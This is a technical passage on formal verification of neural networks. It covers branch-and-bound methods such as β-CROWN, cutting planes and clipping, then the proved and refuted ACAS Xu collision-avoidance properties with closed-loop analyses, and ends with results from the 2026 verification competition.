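Some methods get past the limit without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one unit at a time, but uses the separate inputs to the unit's weighted sum rather than only the sum. Its fast version gave better results than the strongest possible triangle-based method. Other methods relax several units jointly. Both kinds must handle many more possible inequalities, and neither guarantees an answer to every query. Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxations with branch and bound, and the leading verifiers have since done so.

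### Splitting the unstable units

Branch and bound works here much as it does in a mixed-integer optimiser, except that the verifier bounds each case with the less computationally demanding methods above. It stops splitting a case once the bound meets the condition.

The bound of 3 for the two-unit example leaves the query open, so the verifier splits on the first unit:

- *First unit off.* Now h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Since z₂ is at most 2, y is at most 2, and the case is finished.
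- *First unit on.* Now h₁ = z₁, so y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. At (1, 1) this is still 3, so the verifier splits again.
- *First unit on, second unit off or on.* With both units fixed, y is exactly x₁ + x₂ or 2x₁, and neither exceeds 2.

The three finished cases together prove the property. The first split did not improve the bound for one of its two halves. This is common, because splitting a unit helps only if its triangle contributes to the error at the inputs where the bound is worst. Verifiers therefore choose carefully which units to split. A widely used rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and computes their bounds before choosing one.

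Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, compared verifiers on 100 robustness queries about a small image classifier, with a time limit of an hour each. An older verifier that solved a linear program for every case went through about 1,000 cases per query and took 2,368 seconds on average. It ran out of time on 36 per cent of the queries. With the same rule for choosing units, β-CROWN went through 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6 per cent. Filtered smart branching reduced these figures to 208,000 cases, 118 seconds and 3 per cent. (Wang and colleagues took the older verifier's results from its own authors, so the machines were not necessarily the same.)

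The older verifier handled fewer than one case every two seconds, while β-CROWN handled more than 2,000 a second. Most of this difference comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. Computing a CROWN bound is almost entirely matrix multiplication, so a GPU can bound a large batch of cases together. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 cases, and Li and colleagues report batches of tens of thousands. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel because they work through long sequences of steps that depend on one another.

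Applying a weak bound to many small cases also worked better than applying a strong bound once. On 1,000 images and a small convolutional digit classifier, Wang and colleagues found that CROWN alone could prove robustness for 15.8 per cent. PRIMA, a method that relaxes several units jointly, proved 59.8 per cent in an average of 42 seconds per image. Branch and bound with β-CROWN proved 72.7 per cent in 7 seconds. No method could have proved more than 73.2 per cent, because attacks had succeeded on the other images. On a different digit network, a semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter than a linear one but needs far more computation, took over 20 hours per image and proved 43.4 per cent. β-CROWN proved 70.5 per cent in an average of 21 seconds.

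### Making the bounds respect the splits

A split makes one unit linear and restricts the inputs to those that put the unit in the chosen state. Early versions of branch and bound with CROWN did not apply the restriction. For the case where the first unit is off, they replaced h₁ by 0 but still maximised over the whole square, including inputs for which the unit is on.

This makes the bounds looser than necessary and the verifier incomplete. Two splits can contradict each other, leaving a case that contains no inputs. If the verifier does not detect this, it may calculate a bound that fails to meet the condition even after every unit has been split, and then it has no way to continue. Xu and colleagues proved that this can happen, so they called a linear-programming solver when the search could not continue or when 12,000 unfinished cases had accumulated.

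β-CROWN instead builds the restriction into the bound by means of multipliers, a standard device in optimisation. Suppose F is the quantity to bound from above, in a case where z₁ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βz₁ is zero or positive throughout that case, so

F ≤ F − βz₁.

The right-hand side is a valid upper bound at every input in the case. At inputs outside it, z₁ is positive, so the extra term lowers the value. The verifier can therefore still maximise over the whole box, and a well-chosen β stops the excluded inputs from determining the result. For the case where the unit is on, the term is +βz₁.

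For example, suppose a later layer needs an upper limit on x₁ in the case where both units of the example are off. This case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which together imply that x₁ ≤ 0. A plain bound over the square gives 1. With both multipliers set to ½, the bound is

x₁ − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂) = 0,

which is exactly right. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α, and it need not finish, since every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. With the best values, and with the hidden units' limits fixed, Wang and colleagues proved that the result equals that of the linear program with all the split conditions included.

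The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty cases. For example, the units ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(−x − ½) can't both be on, because x would have to be at least ½ and at most −½. Their inputs, z₁ and z₂, always add up to −1. If the verifier gives both the same multiplier β, it adds β(z₁ + z₂) = −β to the bound, which falls without limit as β grows. No real output could satisfy such a bound, so the case is empty. The verifier therefore doesn't need a separate solver, and Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

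### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

Some queries need a huge number of splits because the error comes from the way units interact. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible behaviour that a relaxation allows. In the two-unit example, one suitable cut is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The left side is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is linear, so we only need to check the inequality at the corners of the square. Both sides equal 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners. The cut gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without any splits. No collection of triangles implies this cut, because it involves both units.

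Finding useful cuts in a large network is much harder. General mixed-integer solvers have well-developed methods for this. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such solvers could quickly settle some queries on which the best neural network verifiers timed out, sometimes without any splitting. The paper's method, GCP-CROWN, runs a mixed-integer solver on the CPU with splitting switched off, so that it only produces cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU splits cases and computes bounds, using one extra multiplier for each cut. A cut may involve units from any layers as well as the on-off switches of the mixed-integer encoding.

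Zhang and colleagues solved every query in one established set of image problems, taking under five seconds on average. On a harder set from the 2021 competition, they proved twice as many properties as that year's best tool.

A finished case can also supply a cut. Suppose the verifier has ruled out a violation whenever unit 3 is on and unit 8 is off. If a₃ and a₈ are the units' switches, equal to 1 when on and 0 when off, the inequality a₃ + (1 − a₈) ≤ 1 excludes that combination from the rest of the search. BICCOS, another part of alpha-beta-CROWN, obtains its cuts from such conflicts. These cuts are most useful when they involve few units. If a case took twenty splits to reach, a cut that includes all twenty excludes little beyond that case.

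*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) compares the two kinds of cut on 30 queries from the 2022 competition. β-CROWN without cuts proved 20, in an average of 29 seconds. Cuts from a mixed-integer solver raised this to 25 but increased the average time to 64 seconds. BICCOS also proved 25, in an average of 32 seconds.

NeuralSAT uses conflicts more directly. Its developers describe it as combining bound computation with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logic formulas (tool descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When the solver rules out a violation in one case, it records a logical clause that excludes the combination of splits responsible, such as "unit 3 is off or unit 8 is on". If a later case has unit 3 on, unit 8 must be on too, so the solver does not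 have to try the case where it is off. In the two-unit example, the first finished case yields the clause "unit 1 is on", since no violation is possible when unit 1 is off.

### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also split the input set. If it cuts the box in half along one input, every unit in the network has narrower limits within each half, so all the triangles shrink and many units may become stable.

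In the example, the first bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which doesn't depend on x₂, so cutting along x₁ is the better choice. For x₁ between −1 and 0, each unit's input lies between −2 and 1, and the new triangles give y ≤ 4/3. For x₁ between 0 and 1, they give y ≤ 8/3, which is slightly too high for the proof. A second cut at x₁ = ½ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which finish the proof with three boxes. Li and colleagues describe a general rule for choosing the cut, which is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut where the product is largest. A simpler rule is to cut the longest side.

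Both kinds of splitting needed three cases here, but they behave differently as the query gets tighter. If the limit were exactly 2, the three unit cases would still prove the property, but box splitting never would. Every box around the corner (1, 1), however small, contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so the second unit remains unstable and its triangle adds a small error to the true value of 2. Box splitting with these bounds is guaranteed to finish only if the property holds with some margin. Splitting units always finishes, because there are finitely many units and a case becomes exactly linear when all of them are fixed.

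Input splitting works best on networks with few inputs. Halving each of five input ranges gives 32 boxes, which a GPU handles easily, but halving the ranges of all 3,072 colour values in a small image gives a number of boxes with more than 900 digits. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is why most verifiers for image networks split hidden units instead. For a controller that reads a handful of state variables, input splitting is the better choice, because a single cut in the box can stabilise dozens of hidden units that would otherwise need separate splits.

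What the leading tools split depends on the problem. According to the descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the units of larger ReLU networks. CORA, which computes its bounds with zonotopes on a GPU, splits inputs and units at the same time.

### Discarding the part already proved

When the test fails on a whole box, the linear bound may still prove the property on part of it. The first bound in the example, y ≤ x₁ + 2, shows that y is at most 2.5 wherever x₁ is at most ½. Only inputs with x₁ between ½ and 1 remain, and recomputing the bound on that smaller box gives 2.4, so two bound calculations prove the property without any splits.

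Clip-and-Verify, which became part of alpha-beta-CROWN in 2025, uses this idea throughout the search. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the unsettled inputs, using a formula that takes only a few operations per input. It then recalculates the hidden units' limits from stored linear bounds. On one network this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

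*Complete clipping* applies the condition directly to the limits of individual units, without first rounding the remaining region up to a box. With one condition, finding the best limit requires tuning a single multiplier, which Zhou and colleagues show how to do exactly. With several conditions, the tool tunes the multipliers one after another. This took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear-programming solver, even when stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

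Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of competition queries that are usually solved by input splitting. Each table entry gives the number of cases examined and the total time for the queries that the tool proved. The relaxed clipping figures are for the version that clips each half after a split instead of the whole box before it.

| Queries | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
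|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks used in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the cases in the first set, 79 per cent in the second and 52 per cent in the third. But it was slower than relaxed clipping on the last two, because each case took more work. The number of queries proved rose only from 138 to 139 for ACAS Xu and stayed the same for the other two sets. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of progress by itself.

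The benefit was clearer on harder control problems, where the verifier had to check a stability condition over a large region of states. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, alpha-beta-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. With relaxed clipping, it proved the condition in 58 hours using 2.6 billion cases, and with complete clipping it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. For a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

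Clipping also works with unit splits, since CROWN can turn a condition such as "this unit is on" into a linear condition on the inputs. Zhou and colleagues got a modest improvement by adding clipping to BICCOS, which raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on a set of queries about networks that sort images into 100 classes. At most 168 were provable, so up to 37 true properties remained undecided.

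### Curved functions and what remains of completeness

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU, and a plant's equations of motion often contain sines and products. CROWN-type bounds extend to all of these because they only need a linear upper and lower bound on each function. For a sine on a range where the curve bends one way, one bound is the line joining the two endpoints and the other is a tangent. For a product xy with both factors between 0 and 1, valid bounds include xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y.

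GenBaB, the part of alpha-beta-CROWN that handles such functions, extends splitting to them. It chooses a point s and creates one case with z ≤ s and another with z ≥ s. A ReLU split does the same with s = 0. The cases are easier to bound but not exactly linear, because half of a tanh curve, for example, is still curved. For a product, halving the ranges of both factors reduces the largest error to a quarter, but no number of further splits reduces it to zero.

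Soundness is unaffected because the lines always enclose the true function, but completeness holds only in a weaker form. If a property holds with some margin everywhere, splitting into small enough cases will prove it, provided the bounds become exact as the cases shrink. If the output just reaches its limit somewhere, the search may never end. In a ReLU network, box splitting has this problem, as the corner (1, 1) showed, but unit splitting does not.

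In practice, verification usually reaches the time limit first. Zhou and colleagues tested a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, a type of image network that includes the smooth softmax function. Clipping roughly halved the average time but raised the share of properties proved only from 59 to 61 per cent, against an upper limit of 100 per cent for this set.

The requirement for a margin also affects control problems. The decrease that a Lyapunov function must show at each step shrinks to zero at the target state, which leaves no margin there and very little nearby. In their worked example, Li and colleagues accept violations smaller than 10⁻⁶ so that the verifier can finish. It then proves a slightly weaker condition than the textbook one, and a proof of convergence to the target needs a separate argument for the states closest to it.

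## The ACAS Xu aircraft networks: what was proved and what it left out

Many of the verifiers described so far were tested early on the same 45 small ACAS Xu networks, which convert the positions and speeds of two aircraft into steering advice. These networks make good tests because they are controllers, have only five inputs each and come with ten published properties. In 2017 Reluplex took more than a day to prove some of these properties, but the leading tools now settle each query in seconds. Most of this work concerns single advisories, though, and a proof about an advisory does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other.

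### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to a possible mid-air collision. A newer system, ACAS X, has a variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises horizontal turns. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They solved the model in advance by dynamic programming, working backwards through the encounter to compute the expected cost of each action in every state on a grid. This produced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz and colleagues mention concern about fitting so much data into certified aircraft hardware.

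The designers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The networks are policies, but they were trained by supervised learning, with the table supplying the correct answers, and not by deep reinforcement learning. The first version used a single network. The later version uses 45 networks, gives faster answers and needs less than 3 megabytes.

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of two quantities: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Zero means that they are already at the same altitude. The remaining five quantities are the network's inputs:

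- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the own aircraft's
- the speed of the own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder

Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five scores, one per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

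Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with continuous inputs.

### Ten properties

Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. For these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five advisories. Neither property requires the network to output "clear of conflict", because another advisory could still score lower.

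Under property 3, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the own aircraft. The property covers cases where the own aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The same applies under property 4 when the intruder is just as close but flying in the same direction as the own aircraft, and slower.

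Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", Property 8 allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, each of which had a solution. With a limit of four hours per query, two general-purpose logic solvers found none, two others found two each, and Gurobi found three. Reluplex found all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

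The ten properties took much longer. The table compares the 2017 results with those of the 2026 verification competition. Times are averages per network. The 2026 breakdown by property follows the order of results in the competition's instance table.

| Property | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | Leading tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low score for "clear of conflict", distant intruder | 41 proved (2.7 hours), 4 undecided | 45 proved |
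| 2 | "Clear of conflict" never worst, distant intruder | 1 proved (8 minutes), 35 refuted (39 minutes) | 6 proved, 39 refuted |
| 3 | No "clear of conflict", intruder ahead and approaching | 42 proved (11 minutes) | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 4 | No "clear of conflict", slower intruder ahead | 42 proved (5 minutes) | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | Consistent advice in one region, one network each | 4 proved (5 to 50 hours) | 4 proved |
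| 7 | No strong turn at large vertical separation | Undecided | Refuted |
| 8 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" only | Refuted (11 hours) | Refuted |

Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the 166 queries it decided. Computing time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether a network's advisory stayed the same around a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

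The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, decided every query, proving 139 and refuting 47. Vibecheck is a new tool built with the coding agent Claude Code.

For property 1, alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT typically took about two seconds per network, and Vibecheck took three to five. That is several thousand times faster than Reluplex, although the 2026 tools also had a graphics processor available. Refutations were faster than proofs, and alpha-beta-CROWN usually found a counterexample in about 0.3 seconds. One of the harder proofs, for property 2, took each of the three tools between 13 and 18 seconds, and another took PyRAT 25 seconds.

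Many of the queries no longer need an exact solver. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, decided 92 of the 186 by searching for counterexamples with gradients and then computing CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without any splitting. A perfect score on ACAS Xu is now weak evidence that a tool can handle anything larger.

### What the refuted queries mean

A refutation shows that a network violates a property as written, but the network may not be at fault, and for properties 3 and 4 it probably isn't. Katz and colleagues specified each of these properties for 42 networks and proved it for all 42. The competition extended both properties to the other three networks, and the instance table indicates that the refutations came from those three. They handle cases in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another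 60 seconds. An intruder 1,500 feet ahead at a different altitude will usually be gone by then, so "clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer.

The violations of property 2 are harder to dismiss. If "clear of conflict" has the worst score, the network advises a turn to avoid an intruder more than ten miles away. Katz and colleagues attributed this to a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so that an aircraft already turning may be told to continue, and they accepted that bias. But five of the 2026 refutations appear to concern networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Repeating that advisory would mean not turning, so the bias does not explain these cases.

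The two sets of results also seem to disagree about one network. Among the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, Reluplex refuted property 2 on 35, while the order of the 2026 results implies that it fails on 34. The older answer is more likely to be wrong, because the three leading tools agree on the newer one and Katz and colleagues had warned that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

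The counterexample to property 8 exposed a definite fault, because for that input the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, turned out to be false too. Each of the three leading tools took less than two seconds to find an input for which the network advises a strong turn despite the large vertical separation.

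### Comparing two inputs or two networks

All ten properties concern one network and one input at a time, but some useful properties compare two inputs, such as the requirement that any two similar states, anywhere in the input space, receive similar scores. Katz and colleagues expressed this by placing two copies of a network side by side in one query. That doubled the number of ReLU units, and the query had to cover the whole input space instead of a small region, so Reluplex could prove the property only for small networks.

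The 2026 competition introduced a new file format for queries that use several networks or apply one network more than once. Two new sets, each with 50 queries, used the format for variants of ACAS Xu. The first set concerns monotonicity, which generally means that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools refuted all 50 queries, and a fifth refuted 47.

It is hard to say what these refutations mean for safety, because Ladner and colleagues do not state which inputs and outputs the queries compare. Some scores need not be monotonic. For instance, the best direction for a turn depends on which side the intruder is on, so the score for a left turn may well rise and fall as the intruder's direction changes.

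The second set, called "isomorphic" ACAS Xu, compares pairs of networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 queries and refuted the other four. PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none. Vibecheck decided 38 and CORA 32. PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA had each decided at least 184 of the original 186 queries, so comparing networks was harder for them than checking one, but alpha-beta-CROWN decided every query in both sets. The competition report does not define how closely the outputs must match, so it is unclear how strong the 46 proofs are.

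### Why correct advice may not prevent a collision

Property 3 shows how little a proof about one advisory can establish. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so an intruder 1,800 feet away arrives in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the own aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision is usually defined to include two aircraft at the same altitude passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If these aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision will happen whatever the network advises, and only earlier advice could have prevented it.

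To find out whether the earlier advice is good enough, one has to analyse the closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent all near collisions under favourable conditions:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The own aircraft follows each new advisory immediately and exactly.
- Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder never turns.

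The networks give new advice every second. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. The own aircraft can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

Bak and Tran changed the controller so that it rounds the state to the nearest point on a grid before running a network. All states in one grid cell then receive the same advice, and running the network once shows what that advice is. This avoids analysing the networks layer by layer and works for a network of any size or type, provided that the state has few enough dimensions for a grid.

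The analysis runs backwards from the collisions, which occupy a much smaller part of the state space than the possible starting points:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets, according to position, speed, heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft have been at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each set, compute exactly which states lead into it after one second of following that advisory. This is possible because, for a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion are linear in the positions and velocities.
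3. Find the grid cells that contain these earlier states and run the networks on them. Keep only the cells for which the output is the advisory in question.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the states that are left. If no states remain, nothing can lead to this near collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.

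Bak and Tran then replayed each such path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer came too close, the researchers could halve the grid spacing and search again. They proved that this process must eventually end with either a proof that the rounded controller is safe or a near collision under the original networks. A safety proof for the rounded controller does not carry over to the original networks.

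### The collisions

A grid spacing of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of near-collision states to check. The search usually took less than a minute to find a path that also led to a near collision with the original networks.

In one case, the network advises a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range might solve this. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the own aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the network advises a turn that takes the own aircraft back into that path.

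In a third case, the intruder is relatively slow, flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder's direction passes the point directly behind the own aircraft. There the angle, which is one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, the other end of its range, although the physical situation hardly changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near collision.

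Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, and about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. In another 150 million, the aircraft started at different altitudes and lost their vertical separation during the encounter, and only about one in 20 million ended in a near collision. The own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in any of the simulated near collisions, but the backward search found near collisions at 882 feet per second in the first setting and 964 in the second.

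These results concern an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original lookup table, so they could not tell whether the faults came from the table or from its compression into networks. The tail-chase case also shows a weakness in the usual way of evaluating such systems, which compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

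### Where closed-loop proofs succeeded

Most of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded controller safe for every intruder speed. This required checking 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The property failed again when they lowered the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

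The proof covers speeds of roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour, which few unmanned aircraft reach. It also checks for near collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying directly towards each other can close 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they did not do this.

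Bak and Tran describe an earlier guarantee by Julian and Kochenderfer for Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system that has fewer networks, with half as many units per layer, and operates only within 50,000 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer bounded the networks' outputs to determine which advisories were possible in each of 74 million cells, then worked forwards to find where the aircraft could go next. The analysis took 227 processor hours, most of them spent on the networks.

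Their method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, all of which Bak and Tran excluded. But they fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. This leaves out the most dangerous encounters. In Bak and Tran's constant-altitude simulations, every near collision involved an intruder flying faster than 900 feet per second. The forward method is also incomplete because it follows every possible advisory in a cell, so it may find a path to a collision that the real system could never take.

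Bak and Tran applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two fixed speeds and proved the rounded controller safe in 61 seconds. Much of the difference in time comes from the rounding, which lets one network run cover a whole cell, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer had to bound the output for every point in the cell.

Other researchers have used tools such as NNV and nnenum to analyse the closed loop with the original ACAS Xu networks and no rounding. These analyses also work forwards from the starting states. By 2022 they had succeeded only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states, and none covered the full range of speeds and directions the system was designed for.

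## How cost grows with the network: evidence from the verification competition

The broadest comparison of verifiers beyond ACAS Xu is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million.

### Rules and ranking

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors but include a GPU. Whoever proposes a set of queries also sets the time limit for each query, and the limits in one set should add up to no more than six hours. In a set of 200 queries, that leaves an average of less than two minutes for each.

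A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It gets nothing for an undecided query and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points in each set of queries so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a set of 12 queries the same weight as one of 1,080.

Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Alpha-beta-CROWN decided 3,164 queries and Vibecheck 3,108.

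Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck with Claude Code in two months, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines well-known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that the team calls "maybe new". Two researchers and an AI agent nearly matched a tool that a large group had developed over many years. The two leading tools reached nearly the same limit on the hardest image networks. Both proved 139 properties of the TinyImageNet network, and they proved 127 and 125 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that their shared approach limits them more than code quality does.

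The ranking depends partly on how the competition works. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24 query sets, and developers may adjust their tools to each set in advance. König points out that a verifier's default settings may give quite different results. A verifier without a GPU can run a separate query on each processor core, but this doesn't improve its score because the organisers time one query at a time.

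### Large networks that are easy, small ones that are hard

The table shows seven of the sets. A ResNet is a deep image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, and VGG16 is an older classifier for photographs.

| Query set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 (100%) |
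| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 (84.4%) |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Image classifiers from certified training | not listed | at least 3,072 | 6 min | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |

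Alpha-beta-CROWN decided every query about VGG16, but left some undecided for ResNets with less than a thirtieth as many parameters. It decided only 62 per cent of the queries about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. One of the smallest networks in the competition, with 275 parameters, belongs to a set about a controller's stability. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties in that set, but PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none.

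The proposers selected the queries, so these percentages do not measure how verifiable a typical network is. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that a plain CROWN bound could verify. For the certified-training set, they made sure at least half of the queries had already taken alpha-beta-CROWN more than 100 seconds.

Alpha-beta-CROWN decided every query in 13 of the 24 sets. In the other 11, it failed to answer 209 queries correctly, and 205 of these came from just seven sets, all involving networks that process images.

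### Time per case and number of cases

When a verifier has to split a query into cases, its running time is roughly the time per case multiplied by the number of cases. The number of parameters mainly affects the time per case, because computing a bound means multiplying by every weight matrix. It also affects memory use, which may be one reason only four of the 13 tools decided any VGG16 query.

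The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of splits. If every branch of the search needs ten more splits, there are 1,024 times as many cases. Even a small network can therefore be practically impossible to verify if the verifier has to split dozens of units. No splitting is needed when the first bound settles the query, so a large network can still be easy to verify.

Only unstable units need splitting, and Tjeng and colleagues had found that the number of unstable units predicts running time better than the total number of units. Li and Nguyen (2025) ran something close to a controlled experiment on this in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, ReluSplitter, replaces stable units with unstable ones without changing the network's function.

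It relies on the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). In their example, a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The unit's input is between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and puts three units in place of the original:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
- b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
- output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

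The output is the same as before, but both new units are unstable, because the input of the first lies between −1.5 and 2.5 and the input of the second lies between −2.5 and 1.5. The example network now has four unstable units instead of two, so there are 16 conceivable combinations of their states instead of four.

The bounds also become looser. When x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, the original unit outputs exactly 4.5. At that point the triangle relaxation lets a and b vary independently between 0 and about 0.94, so the verifier must allow for any output from 3.56 to 5.44.

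On a set of fully connected digit classifiers, ReluSplitter made verification more than five times slower on average. On convolutional and residual image networks, it left queries that had taken less than two minutes still undecided after twenty. The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because ReluSplitter adds units and a layer to the network. The extra size must cause some of the slowdown, but one more layer is unlikely to account for a tenfold increase.

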